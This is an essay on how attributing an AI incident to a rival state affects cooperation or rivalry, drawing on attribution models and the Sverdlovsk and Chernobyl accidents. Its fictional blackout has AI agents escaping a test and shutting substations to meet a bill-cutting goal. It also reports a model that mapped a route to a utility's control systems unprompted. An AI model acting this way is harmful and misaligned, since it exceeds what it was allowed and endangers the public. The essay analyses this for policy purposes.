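# Blaming a Rival State for an AI Incident: Does the Shock Lead to Cooperation or Rivalry?

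## What it means to blame a rival state, and why it could change the response

Attribution is a judgement about who or what caused an incident, and whether it was deliberate. Governments make such judgements after assassinations, epidemics, crashes and computer intrusions, usually in a hurry and on poor evidence. The judgement matters more with artificial intelligence (AI) because the two leading states, the United States and China, compete to develop the technology but also have some reason to agree on restrictions. If officials in one state came to think the other was behind a serious AI incident, they might compete harder, or the shock might lead both governments to negotiate. It is unclear which is likelier and how much blame affects the outcome, and much of the evidence comes from older technologies.

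Blaming a state can involve a lot of judgement, as a fictional case shows. One January night, a power cut in one of two rival states leaves twenty million people without electricity for four days. Investigators find that AI agents (programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) opened the circuit breakers at about two hundred substations. A company in the other state had developed the model, and the agents ran on servers that somebody had rented there. Nobody claims responsibility.

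Officials in the injured state can read this incident in three ways, and the breakers, servers and model involved are the same in each. On the hostile-act reading, the rival state caused the incident deliberately. For example, its intelligence service told the agents to bring the grid down. On the negligence reading, the rival caused the incident through carelessness or made it worse by concealment. Perhaps the company had watched its agents break out of a test two weeks earlier, the ministry that supervises it knew, and neither warned anyone. On the shared-hazard reading, the technology itself caused the incident and could harm any country that uses it. For example, someone gave the agents a routine task such as cutting a customer's energy bill, and they found they could do it by switching off substations. The same thing could happen next month in the rival's own grid.

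The remedy depends on how a government explains the incident. A government that blames a hostile act will look for ways to punish the rival and hold it back. Two of these come up constantly in AI policy: export controls, which deny another state goods, computing power or know-how, and racing, which means speeding up development, with less attention to safety, to avoid falling behind a rival. Neither does much about agents that go wrong for everyone. The natural remedy for that problem is joint limits, meaning restrictions on developing or using a technology that rival states accept together. A government that blames negligence also has a grievance, but it wants the rival to take better care and give earlier warning, and it can only get those by dealing with the rival. It might ask for an incident channel, an agreed line through which states warn or question each other about an incident.

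### Tracing an incident and reading a motive

Attribution can mean several things. Technical attribution examines physical and digital evidence, such as code, logs, servers and the model that the agents ran on. Legal attribution determines whether an act counts as the act of a state. Under international law, a state is responsible for the acts of its own organs and of private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, so a rented server in the rival's capital is weak evidence of state responsibility. Political attribution is a government's decision to treat some party as responsible. In public attribution, a government or company openly names the party it holds responsible.

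A government can be privately sure who is responsible and say nothing, so Egloff and Smeets, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, treat the decision to go public as a separate question. They also note that states have become better at attribution, and that investigators have attributed a lot of the significant activity in cyberspace, despite the conventional wisdom about anonymous hackers. Finding a culprit's machines is therefore less of a problem than what comes after.

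*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) explains why an attacker's motive is harder to establish than the method. It divides attribution into three layers: technicians ask how the intrusion worked, analysts ask how the overall operation was designed and what kind of attacker ran it, and officials ask who was responsible and why. Forensic evidence can settle how an intruder got in, but establishing a motive requires forming and testing hypotheses. By the time a finding reaches political leaders, it may contain a good deal of assumption and judgement, and more technical detail does not make conclusions about responsibility and motive certain.

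Even a good trace may not show whether a state was responsible. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, describe the 2007 attack that flooded Estonia's internet infrastructure with traffic. Early accusations fell on Russia, which denied responsibility, and the person who eventually paid a fine was an Estonian citizen of Russian ethnicity. Even if a trail ends at a military base, it may be unclear whether anyone in command approved the operation. Intruders can also alter or fake digital records and make an attack look like an accident or incompetence, so treating an incident as a shared hazard isn't necessarily the safe default. The University of Michigan's *When Foreign Hackers Strike, When Should We Retaliate?*, a press summary of the same research, reports that investigators can often trace the area of origin easily but have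 much more difficulty telling whether the hackers acted for their state. Governments can exploit this difficulty by handing the work to non-state agents, a tactic discussed in the academic paper *Honing Cyber Attribution*.

Once investigators know who launched the AI agents, they still have to find out whether the agents did what their operators wanted. In the fictional blackout, the rival's spies might have sent the agents only to map the grid. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay of August 2026, describes a small real precedent reported by the security firm Dragos. Attackers used Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic, to break into a Mexican municipal water utility. They had no prior aim of reaching its physical machinery, but the model identified the control systems without prompting, rated them highly valuable and drew up a route to them. The attempt failed. The attackers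 clearly meant some kind of harm, but the most dangerous part of the plan came from the model. One incident can therefore be both a hostile act and a shared hazard.

### Three expectations

The simplest view is that the response depends on who or what is blamed. The security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis set out in 1978, supports this view. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, consider it as relevant to cyberwarfare as to conventional warfare. A state that arms to make itself safer makes its neighbours less safe, the neighbours arm in turn, and governments that all wanted to avoid a contest end up in one. Whether this happens depends a good deal on what each state believes about the other's intentions, and a serious incident provides evidence about those intentions. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*,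 lists what states often do once they believe that another is hostile to their interests. They realign their alliances, build arms, mobilise troops, strike first, or adopt policies that drain the hostile state's resources. Export controls on computer chips are an example of the last. If the technology is found to be at fault, there is no hostile state to act against, and the obvious response is to work on prevention. Officials in crisis exercises have chosen incompatible responses for different culprits.

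This view underlies a popular hope about AI. Some writers on AI policy expect a "warning shot", an incident serious enough to reveal a larger danger but short of catastrophe, to produce international agreement if it can be clearly attributed. That condition is sensible, because while the cause is in dispute, each government can adopt whichever account suits it best, the party that fears blame has a motive to withhold data, and negotiators do not know exactly what their treaty is supposed to prevent. Nobody claims that clear attribution is enough, since the other conditions include an existing body that can convene the parties, harm that crosses borders, and a remedy that somebody has already worked out.

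But whether clear attribution helps cooperation depends on what investigators prove. Proof that agents of a common type did the damage by themselves should make an agreement easier to reach, but by the logic of Trager's list, proof that a hostile ministry ordered the attack helps the people who want to arm.

There is also evidence that blame sometimes leads to no remedy. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state hacking group had used its model to automate most of the work in several successful intrusions. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* counts this as a missed signal, because the biggest reaction in Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. An accident at an American company in July 2026, with no foreign state to blame, brought demands for answers from a House subcommittee's leaders and fifteen state attorneys general. Lack of publicity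 does not explain the difference well, since the Chinese case made the front pages. The essay gives two possible reasons for the muted response to that case: the model still needed a human operator, and the damage was too small for the public to notice. The later incident also made a more dramatic story. Still, when a well-placed source finds that a rival state committed a hostile act, that evidently does not start a spiral of rivalry by itself.

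On a more sceptical view, existing relations between states decide both the blame and the remedy, and the incident is mostly an occasion for them. Rid and Buchanan write that "attribution is what states make of it". They observe that an inquiry need not start with forensic evidence, because the wider geopolitical situation, or even intuition, can give officials a lead before technicians have found anything. At the political level, they argue, attribution depends on what is at stake, above all the damage. The Internet Governance Project's *Understanding transnational attribution* goes further and warns that governments can be strategic and even deceitful about whom they name.

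For AI, the sceptic can point out that measures against China were in place before the incidents. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces the story of a race with China from 2017 through industry lobbying, military budgets and the Biden administration's October 2022 export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment. No AI disaster prompted any of this. One researcher told Transformer that in Washington you could "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The article also describes a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai who complained that the American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. If trust is already that low, people would probably be quick to blame a rival state for a blackout.

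Transformer's article argues against the race story, so its account of motives calls for some caution. It also contains a fact that weakens the sceptic's case. The rivalry was much the same under Biden and Trump, yet the Biden administration used it to justify denying China advanced chips, while David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese systems to run on American chips than to push China into making its own. Bad relations therefore do not dictate a particular remedy, though they do seem to make some, such as joint limits, hard to propose.

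The remaining expectation, and the least intuitive, is that blame gives the accuser leverage, which can produce an agreement. An accused government may dislike exposure or fear the sanctions that could follow, and a promise to stop is an easy way out. Rid and Buchanan remark that public attribution can itself lead offenders to abort an operation or change their tactics. For this to work, others have to believe the accusation. The Internet Governance Project notes that states often base their claims on intelligence they refuse to publish, so doubts about the findings persist. The accuser also needs something to threaten with. Edwards and colleagues note that a victim who publicly blames a perpetrator without backing it up only looks weak.

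Historical cases can help distinguish these expectations, at least roughly. If blame determines the remedy, a change in the finding of blame should change the policy even if relations stay the same. If relations determine it, the policy should have been under way before the incident, and governments should interpret similar incidents differently depending on who was involved. If blame works as leverage, a public accusation should be followed by a credible threat and then concessions from the accused.

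### A worked game

A small game makes the logic easier to check. All the numbers are invented, and only their order and rough proportions matter. Two rival states have agreed to limit a dangerous line of AI development, and each must decide whether to keep to the limits or race in secret. The table gives the payoffs to the state that later suffers the incident.

| What the two states do | Payoff at the start | Payoff after a shared-hazard finding |
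|---|---|---|
| Both limit | 3 | 3 |
| The injured state limits, the rival races | −2 | −3 |
| The injured state races, the rival limits | 2 | 1 |
| Both race | 0 | −2 |

At the start, mutual restraint is the best outcome for everybody, so a state's only reason to race is the fear that it alone will keep the bargain. Game theorists call this structure a stag hunt. Let q be the chance that the rival keeps its word. Limiting then yields 3q − 2(1 − q), which is 5q − 2, and racing yields 2q, so limiting is better when q is greater than 2/3. If the injured state starts with q = 0.75, limiting is worth slightly more than racing (1.75 against 1.5), and the state keeps to the limits.

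Now the power fails, and investigators report a hostile act. Suppose this finding is three times as likely if the rival is untrustworthy as if it is trustworthy. The odds that the rival is trustworthy were 3 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, divides them by three, which leaves odds of 1 to 1, or q = 0.5. Limiting is now worth 0.5 and racing is worth 1, so the state races. The technology and the payoffs are the same as before, but the state now trusts the rival less.

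A shared-hazard finding changes the payoffs. It gives no evidence about the rival's honesty, so q stays at 0.75, but it shows that racing is more dangerous than anyone had thought. In the right-hand column, each state that races therefore lowers both states' payoffs by 1. Limiting now yields 6q − 3 and racing 3q − 2, so limiting is the better choice whenever q exceeds 1/3. The extra harm from the rival's racing falls on the injured state whatever it does, so it cancels out of the comparison. The threshold drops because of the harm that the state's own racing would do to itself. A government that believed its own laboratories were immune to the hazard would therefore see no reason to stop, even after learning of the same danger.

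The mixed case, in which a hostile service launched agents that then ran out of control, combines both changes. With q = 0.5 and the new payoffs, limiting is worth 0 and racing −0.5, so limiting is still the better choice even though the rival looks less trustworthy and the technology more dangerous. With the original payoffs, a finding would lead the state to race if it were more than 1.5 times as likely with an untrustworthy rival as with a trustworthy one. With the hazard added, the state would tolerate a much less trustworthy rival, and the finding would have to be more than six times as likely.

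The starting value of q reflects the sceptic's expectation. A state that began at 0.95 would drop only to about 0.86 after the hostile-act finding and would keep limiting, whereas a state that began at 0.6 was already racing before the blackout. Leverage can also preserve the limits. If the finding leaves a 50% chance that the rival is untrustworthy, and the threat of penalties that comes with blame would make more than a third of such rivals behave after all, q rises back above 2/3 and the limits survive.

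The model omits a good deal, some of which matters for the answer. The rival doesn't react to being accused, but a government that knows it is innocent would presumably trust its accuser less, and a fall in both states' q is worse than a fall in one. The model also treats the finding as settled, although investigators may be wrong. It has only one round, so neither state can build or lose a reputation. It leaves out inspectors, who would let a state check on its rival instead of trusting it, as well as companies, voters and the option of hardening the grid. It also has no separate column for negligence. A finding of concealment would lower q somewhat and make racing somewhat less attractive, and without real numbers we can't tell from the game which effect is larger.

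### Deterrence when the finding may be wrong

Baliga and colleagues start from the possibility of error. Their model has one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to strike, and it does so if the gain seems worth the risk of retaliation. The defender then receives a signal, which represents everything she knows about the event, such as which systems it hit, where the servers were, and the style of the code. The signal can mislead her in three ways, all of which have happened in real cases.

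A false alarm means seeing an attack where there was none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent attempt by Russian hackers to break into its voter database, but the activity came from testers hired by the party's own Michigan branch. Detection failure means not recognizing a real attack. Iran at first blamed the breakdown of its centrifuges on faulty parts, bad engineering or domestic sabotage, when the cause was Stuxnet, a computer worm built to wreck them. Misidentification means blaming the wrong suspect for a real attack. In 1998 the United States traced intrusions into military networks to Abu Dhabi, suspected Iraq, and sent a strike team. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. An AI accident that officials mistook for a hostile act would count as a false alarm.

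The defender gains y, a number between 0 and 1, if she retaliates against the guilty party, and loses 1 − y if she hits an innocent one. She therefore retaliates only if she thinks a suspect is guilty with a probability above 1 − y. If y is one quarter, she needs to be more than 75 percent sure. She uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability from how well the signal fits each suspect and how often each suspect attacks in general. If the signal fits two states equally well but one attacks four times as often as the other, she will put 80 percent on that one, which is enough for her to retaliate.

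This gives the sceptic's expectation a reasonable basis. Officials who blame the usual suspect on thin evidence need not be prejudiced, since the usual suspect is often responsible. But other states can reason the same way. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, every ambiguous attack looks more like its work, so the others come under less suspicion and attack more as well. Baliga and colleagues call this strategic complementarity, and they prove that it leads to a single equilibrium in which a rise in one state's aggression raises everyone's. Their model also predicts that attackers will prefer to impersonate states that are aggressive and whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify. American authorities concluded that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. The attackers chose North Korea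 because it was a plausible culprit.

Better evidence mostly helps with all this. In the model, a defender always gains from fewer false alarms. She also gains from detecting more attacks if she correctly identifies the newly detected attackers, or if detecting them does not affect how well she identifies attackers. She is even better off missing an attack than detecting it and suspecting the wrong party. But two kinds of improvement can backfire.

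One is better detection that comes with worse identification. The paper's example uses made-up numbers, with Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as possible attackers. At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, but its two alarm signals, one pointing to each rival, are reliable enough that it retaliates after either. It then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi. Iran can no longer trust the Saudi-looking signal and stops retaliating after it, so Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. That makes the Israeli-looking signal unreliable too, and Iran stops retaliating after it. In the new equilibrium Iran detects more attacks than before but never retaliates, and both rivals attack whenever they can.

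The other is the pursuit of certainty. Suppose American analysts discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. They can now be sure that North Korea is behind any attack containing the snippet. But an attack from North Korean servers without it now looks more like a false alarm, because analysts would have half expected to see the snippet. The United States becomes slower to act on the ordinary evidence, and in the paper's numerical example North Korea's attack rate rises from one in four opportunities to one in three. The parallel with AI incidents is fairly direct, since tools that could prove beyond doubt which company's model was behind some attacks might make governments hesitate to respond to all the others.

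A defender does better if she can commit in advance to retaliate more than she would want to after the fact, at least for some signals, and possibly less after very ambiguous ones. She should aim the extra threats at the adversaries who are easiest to deter, who are not necessarily the most aggressive. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, written for a general audience, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky use this reasoning to warn against a policy that concentrates on China and Russia and retaliates forcefully against every attack. Such a policy tempts other adversaries to attack, risks hitting the wrong party and could escalate into catastrophe.

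This model does not include cooperation, since the defender can only retaliate or refrain and cannot offer a treaty. It also leaves out carelessness, because every attack is deliberate. Within those limits, the result on false alarms matters most for AI. In the model, quickly establishing that an incident was an accident strengthens deterrence because the remaining alarms are more credible, though this work is often thought of as a courtesy to the rival.

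### When blame pays

Baliga and colleagues assume that a defender who knows the culprit will want to hit back. Edwards and colleagues drop that assumption. In their "blame game", an attacker A gains G from an attack on a victim B, who then chooses whether to blame A. The outcome depends on whether A is vulnerable to blame. A may be vulnerable because it is open to a counterattack, or because its international standing is shaky enough for exposure to hurt it. If B blames a vulnerable attacker, A loses an amount l and B gains g. If A is not vulnerable, blame does not hurt it, and B takes a loss for having tried. B also loses something by staying silent, mainly through public outcry.

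B may know which kind of attacker it faces. If so, it always blames a vulnerable one, and it blames an invulnerable one only when silence would cost more than a futile accusation. If B does not know, it has to go by v, its estimate of the chance that A is vulnerable. Let C be the cost of blaming an invulnerable attacker and n the cost of silence. Blaming brings g with probability v and costs C otherwise, so it beats silence when vg − (1 − v)C is greater than −n, which rearranges to

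v > (C − n) / (g + C).

With the invented values g = 2, C = 4 and n = 1, B must think there is at least a one-in-two chance that blame will hurt A. If the outcry grows until n = 3, a one-in-six chance is enough. So public anger can push a government to name a culprit it has little hope of affecting, and an AI incident that left millions of people without power would cause a great deal of anger. Edwards and colleagues see this in the American decision to publicly blame Russia for the hacking of the Democratic Party in 2016, at a time when President Obama said he doubted that public shaming would have much effect on the Russians.

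Staying silent can be just as rational as blaming a rival publicly. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack or accuse anyone. Japan did not directly accuse China when Chinese exports of rare earths, which Japan's electronics industry needed, stopped during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. Both governments knew who was responsible but had no good way to respond, and blaming the rival without responding would have made that obvious. The AI incidents that governments publicly blame on rivals are therefore a selected sample of those they privately blame on rivals, which makes historians' work harder.

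The model's main result is that peace requires both sides to be vulnerable to blame, and even then the loss from exposure generally has to exceed the gain from attacking. The leverage expectation should therefore hold only for a state that has something to lose from an accusation. A state that has already written off its reputation or its trade with the accuser should concede little or nothing. Better forensics alone won't change this, but a smaller gain from attacking or a greater loss from exposure does deter attacks. Edwards and colleagues were surprised to find that a victim rarely gains by improving its attribution. They do see a benefit if both sides improve their attribution together, because a state that cannot tell who is attacking it, and expects to be a victim anyway, may decide that it has little to lose by striking first.

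Their last question is closest to the fictional blackout. Two vulnerable states are at peace, and then a third party or an accident seriously damages one of them. If the injured state believes the other was responsible, the ordinary conditions for blame apply even though it is mistaken. The accused state must then decide whether to attack in turn, weighing the same considerations of gain, exposure and the other side's confidence. If the conditions hold on both sides, the incident ends the peace, even if neither state wanted this and each acted rationally on what it believed.

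## Two Soviet accidents: Sverdlovsk in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, and killed at least 68 people. In April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. Soviet officials hid both accidents at first. Foreign governments blamed the Soviet Union for both, and Western governments were angry each time. Sverdlovsk led to more than a decade of accusation and denial, but two treaties followed Chernobyl within five months. Because the same rival was blamed both times, comparing the accidents should show what matters besides blame, but only roughly, since there are just two cases and the Soviet leadership had changed in between.

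The obvious complaint about both accidents was negligence, made worse by concealment. The Americans also complained that the Sverdlovsk plant was illegal. Western governments did not claim that either accident was an attack on another country.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons, but it allows research for protective purposes and has no inspectors. Britain's draft included verification and a ban on research. According to slides by CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, American and Soviet negotiators left both out of the final text. The Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1975 and declared that it had no such weapons.

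A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt published the first report of the outbreak in October 1979. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, shows how American analysts changed their minds over the following months. In October the CIA regarded a germ-weapon accident as only one possible explanation of the rumours. After fuller émigré reports early in 1980, analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and learned that the defence minister had visited the city.

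By March 1980 an intelligence committee had concluded that an accident at the Sverdlovsk site caused the outbreak, and that the quantity released was more than any peaceful purpose would need. Its findings, published in the State Department's *Intelligence Assessment* (1980), also gave a "high probability" that a weapons programme was still active there. The State Department disagreed on the last point because it thought the accident was evidence of weapons stocks but did not prove current production.

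The American ambassador raised the matter in Moscow on 17 March, and the story was in the press a day later. The Soviet foreign ministry replied on 20 March that there had been an "ordinary outbreak" among animals, which had spread to people who ate meat sold without veterinary checks (State Department, *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department of State*, 1980). It also complained about the timing, accusing Washington of inventing a pretext to cast a shadow on the convention while its first review conference was meeting in Geneva. The American diplomat who received the reply answered that the United States had to raise the incident before the conference ended.

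Washington handled its accusation clumsily. Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* reported that a State Department spokesman called the Soviet explanation of infected meat "plausible", and that senior officials there later said they were not satisfied with it. *US rejects Soviet anthrax claim* (Beecher, 1980) reported that by the end of the month the administration had decided to reject the explanation outright. Some American allies and independent experts thought the evidence for the accusation was thin.

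Bad relations probably had some effect on the American accusation. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, between the CIA's cautious October report and the March accusation. But the evidence also improved a good deal in those months, so the analysts' change of mind doesn't need a political explanation. Relations seem to have mattered more for the consequences. They were already breaking down, and Sverdlovsk made them worse. The official American history, the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume XXVI*, lists Sverdlovsk beside the invasion and reports of Soviet chemical warfare among the things that jeopardised President Carter's arms control plans. Talks on anti-satellite weapons and on arms sales mostly ended in early 1980.

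### Twelve years of denial

The meat story was false but plausible. Anthrax occurs naturally in the region's soil, contaminated feed had caused small outbreaks among American livestock, and Soviet vets had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people. American analysts also couldn't explain all the deaths by airborne spores alone. They believed that inhaled anthrax killed within days, but people kept dying for nearly two months, so they supposed that airborne spores caused the early deaths and meat from infected cattle the later ones. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence, pointed out that the reports contained no sign of intestinal anthrax, which infected meat would cause. He also doubted the sources, who were mostly passing on what Soviet doctors had told them.

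The Reagan administration then damaged its own case on Sverdlovsk by pairing it with a second charge, that the Soviet Union and its allies were using a fungal poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. This was apparently a false alarm. Meselson reported in the newsletter of the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (1991), that no properly examined sample of the yellow material had proved to be anything but bee droppings. Baliga and colleagues' model predicts that false alarms make genuine ones less credible, and that is roughly what happened. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* (1988) treated both charges as largely discredited. Meselson told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence on Sverdlovsk supported the Soviet explanation.

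Outsiders could not settle the question because Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners. In 1983, Soviet scientists who knew about the outbreak seemed likely to visit the United States, but then a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and Meselson heard that the atmosphere was no longer favourable. When the scientists came in 1988, they had an explanation for why so many of the dead were men. They said that the head of the household got the biggest portion of meat, and that heavy drinking had given many men ulcers or gastritis, which made them more susceptible.

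The truth came out only as the Soviet state collapsed. Russian journalists began demanding an investigation in 1990. Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. As president of Russia, he told President Bush in February 1992 that the Americans had been right about the accident, and he said so publicly that May. He added that the KGB had admitted the military's responsibility at the time, and that an order then went out to scrap the facilities. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79* (1992), he later learned that the laboratories had moved elsewhere and kept operating.

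Meselson then led a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. They saw autopsy slides with the damage typical of inhaled anthrax, interviewed survivors and mapped where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction just before the outbreak. Rediscovered studies from the 1950s explained the late deaths, since they indicated that inhaled spores could take weeks to make someone ill. The leak happened because workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody had replaced it, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a review of such leaks.

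Some arguments continued after the confirmation. Meselson's team estimated that between a few milligrams and a gram had been released, an amount that could still fit defensive research. American weapons experts laughed at that figure, and military intelligence had estimated up to 10 kilograms. A Russian general was still denying the leak in 1998. He favored the explanation that someone had sabotaged the institute to discredit it, which he said had scored highest of three explanations in a computer analysis he had run.

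### What the accusation did to the treaty

The American charge failed as leverage. For blame to succeed, Edwards and colleagues require that the accused have something to lose by exposure, but Moscow had more to lose by confessing than by denying. Confessing would have meant admitting to a treaty breach and probably giving up a programme that the military wanted to keep. Denial carried little risk while foreigners couldn't visit the city and respectable scientists found the story believable. The accident didn't restrain the programme either. Production moved to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where a new plant had an estimated capacity of 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days.

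Trust in the convention suffered. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of germ weapons quoted in Chas Bartolome (2022), thought that the achievement of the 1970s "had been, at least in part, reversed". In an October 1986 memo, *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979, and Soviet Compliance*, the biologist Joshua Lederberg still named the outbreak as one of the main incidents that had hindered confidence in Soviet compliance. Even so, the treaty survived. The United States neither withdrew nor went back to making germ weapons, though a government that had decided its main rival was cheating might have done both.

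The parties even strengthened the treaty a little. *Second treaty review conference calls for measures to strengthen biological weapons ban*, a report on the Geneva conference of September 1986, lists the measures they agreed by consensus: exchanging data on laboratories that handle high-risk organisms, reporting outbreaks of disease that seemed to deviate from normal patterns, encouraging contacts between scientists and promoting the publication of research. The item on unusual outbreaks fits what happened at Sverdlovsk. The measures were modest, since nobody could inspect a laboratory to check a declaration. Washington later complained that the Soviet declarations left out some suspected sites, though they did include the Sverdlovsk site, as a military epidemiology centre.

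The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention while negotiating with it on the same treaty. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency made the charge in a public booklet, *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*. According to Meselson, the two governments nonetheless played leading and constructive roles in reaching that September's agreements. The charge, which was unresolved at the time and later proved true, probably limited how much their cooperation could achieve.

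### Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn other governments. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away, and Swedish officials began asking where the fallout had come from. That evening, nearly three days after the explosion, the Soviet news agency announced the accident in a few sentences.

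A week later, the leaders of the seven big Western economies met in Tokyo and criticised the Soviet Union by name for failing to provide prompt information. President Reagan said that an accident that contaminated several countries was not simply an internal matter. But the Tokyo statement also welcomed Soviet talks with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear energy, and called for a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since March 1985, first spoke about the accident on television on 14 May. He accused Western governments and media of using it for an anti-Soviet campaign, then proposed a similar remedy, an early-warning system run through the IAEA.

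In late August a Soviet delegation under the chemist Valery Legasov spent several days in Vienna explaining the accident to foreign experts, in much more detail than the experts had expected. The disclosure was enough for an agreement, though it later proved incomplete. The delegation put most of the blame on the operators, who had broken rules during a safety test, and played down design faults, including control rods that could briefly raise the reactor's power when they were meant to shut it down. The IAEA's safety advisers largely accepted this version in 1986, but gave the design much more weight in a revised report in 1992.

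Western governments had a mixed reading of Chernobyl from the start. They blamed the Soviet Union for concealment, and perhaps for a bad reactor, but they also ran reactors themselves and could see that fallout crosses borders. Chernobyl resembles the mixed case in the worked game, with negligence in place of a hostile act.

### What the two conventions require

A special session of the IAEA's general conference adopted both treaties on 26 September 1986. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states, which it received on the first day, and it entered into force a month later (IAEA, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986).

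The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (text reproduced by the Centre for International Law, 1986) applies when an accident releases or is likely to release radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another country's safety. The state responsible must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must promptly follow up with what it knows about the cause, the size and make-up of the release, the weather, and its own protective measures. It must also answer reasonable requests for more information, and every member must name a contact point available at all times. The companion treaty on assistance lets an affected country request experts and equipment, and members tell the IAEA in advance what they could offer.

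The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires states to report covered accidents "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to report. A state has to share only the information it has at that point, and it can opt out of binding arbitration when it joins. States do not have to report an accident whose effects stay inside their borders, so a nuclear equivalent of Sverdlovsk would have fallen outside the treaty. Accidents with nuclear weapons are not covered either, though states "may" report them, and the nuclear powers have said that they would.

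Most importantly, the 1986 treaties set no rules for reactors themselves. Neither treaty limits how many a state builds or sets a design standard, and the Soviet Union kept running reactors of the Chernobyl type. Governments adopted a convention on the safety of civil nuclear plants only in 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. In 1986 they agreed to a channel for reporting incidents and a promise of help, which is much less than joint limits. Chernobyl therefore does not prove that a disaster can make rivals restrain a technology.

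### Why the results differed

In late August 1986 Soviet scientists in Vienna gave a fairly frank account of the Chernobyl accident. In September the Soviet health ministry added a claim about bone meal made from infected cattle to its story that contaminated meat had caused the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, and Soviet officials presented this version to the review conference in Geneva. Leitenberg called the Soviet explanations given there and in Washington in 1988 "a consciously contrived fraud". Within a few weeks, Gorbachev's government had told foreigners most of the truth about one accident and lied about the other, so neither his character nor the general state of relations can explain the difference. Chernobyl was an embarrassment at a civil reactor, but admitting the Sverdlovsk leak would have exposed a secret military plant that violated the treaty.

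Hoffman (2010), an introduction to internal Soviet documents, reports that the leadership debated the cover-up of the germ programme in the last years of the Cold War but still rebuffed Western protests. States also would not bind themselves to report accidents with weapons under the 1986 convention on notification of nuclear accidents, even though an international agency already existed and relations were improving. That refusal is an awkward precedent for AI, because the same model may have civil and military uses.

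Disclosure therefore depended partly on what had blown up and partly on the wind. Radiation from Chernobyl set off instruments in Sweden, so foreign governments had their own measurements and the Soviet Union could not credibly deny the accident. The Sverdlovsk spores fell on a Soviet city and Soviet farms, and left the Americans with émigré rumours and pictures of trucks. If hospitals in a neighbouring country had filled with anthrax patients, the Soviet claim that contaminated meat caused the outbreak would probably not have lasted until 1992. Investigators of COVID-19's origin have faced a related difficulty, because the disease crossed borders but the early evidence stayed in one country. Chernobyl's fallout also landed on Western fields, which gave Western governments a direct interest in future warnings. Because the fallout provided both better evidence and a shared interest, we cannot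 tell from this case which counted for more.

The IAEA clearly helped after Chernobyl. Both superpowers belonged to it, its director general was in Moscow within two weeks, and it could call a conference. The biological convention had no such organisation. But an agency is of limited use when the accused state controls access to the site. In April 1980 American diplomats expected that if Moscow asked the World Health Organization to investigate Sverdlovsk, the inquiry would be on Soviet terms and would keep foreign specialists out of the city.

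Chernobyl arguably deserves less credit for the cooperation that followed. The IAEA had published guidelines on mutual assistance in 1984 and on reporting cross-border releases in 1985, partly in response to the American reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so most of the ideas were already on paper when drafting began in 1986. East-West relations were also already thawing. Reagan and Gorbachev had met in Geneva in November 1985, and in September 1986 East and West agreed in Stockholm to allow inspections of each other's military exercises. The Geneva conference on germ weapons finished its work on 26 September, the same day the IAEA adopted its conventions, although no new anthrax leak had prompted it. On this view, the thaw would have produced something similar without the accident. A more cynical explanation is that governments with nuclear industries wanted to reassure the public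 without closing any plants, and a duty to notify neighbouring countries let them do so.

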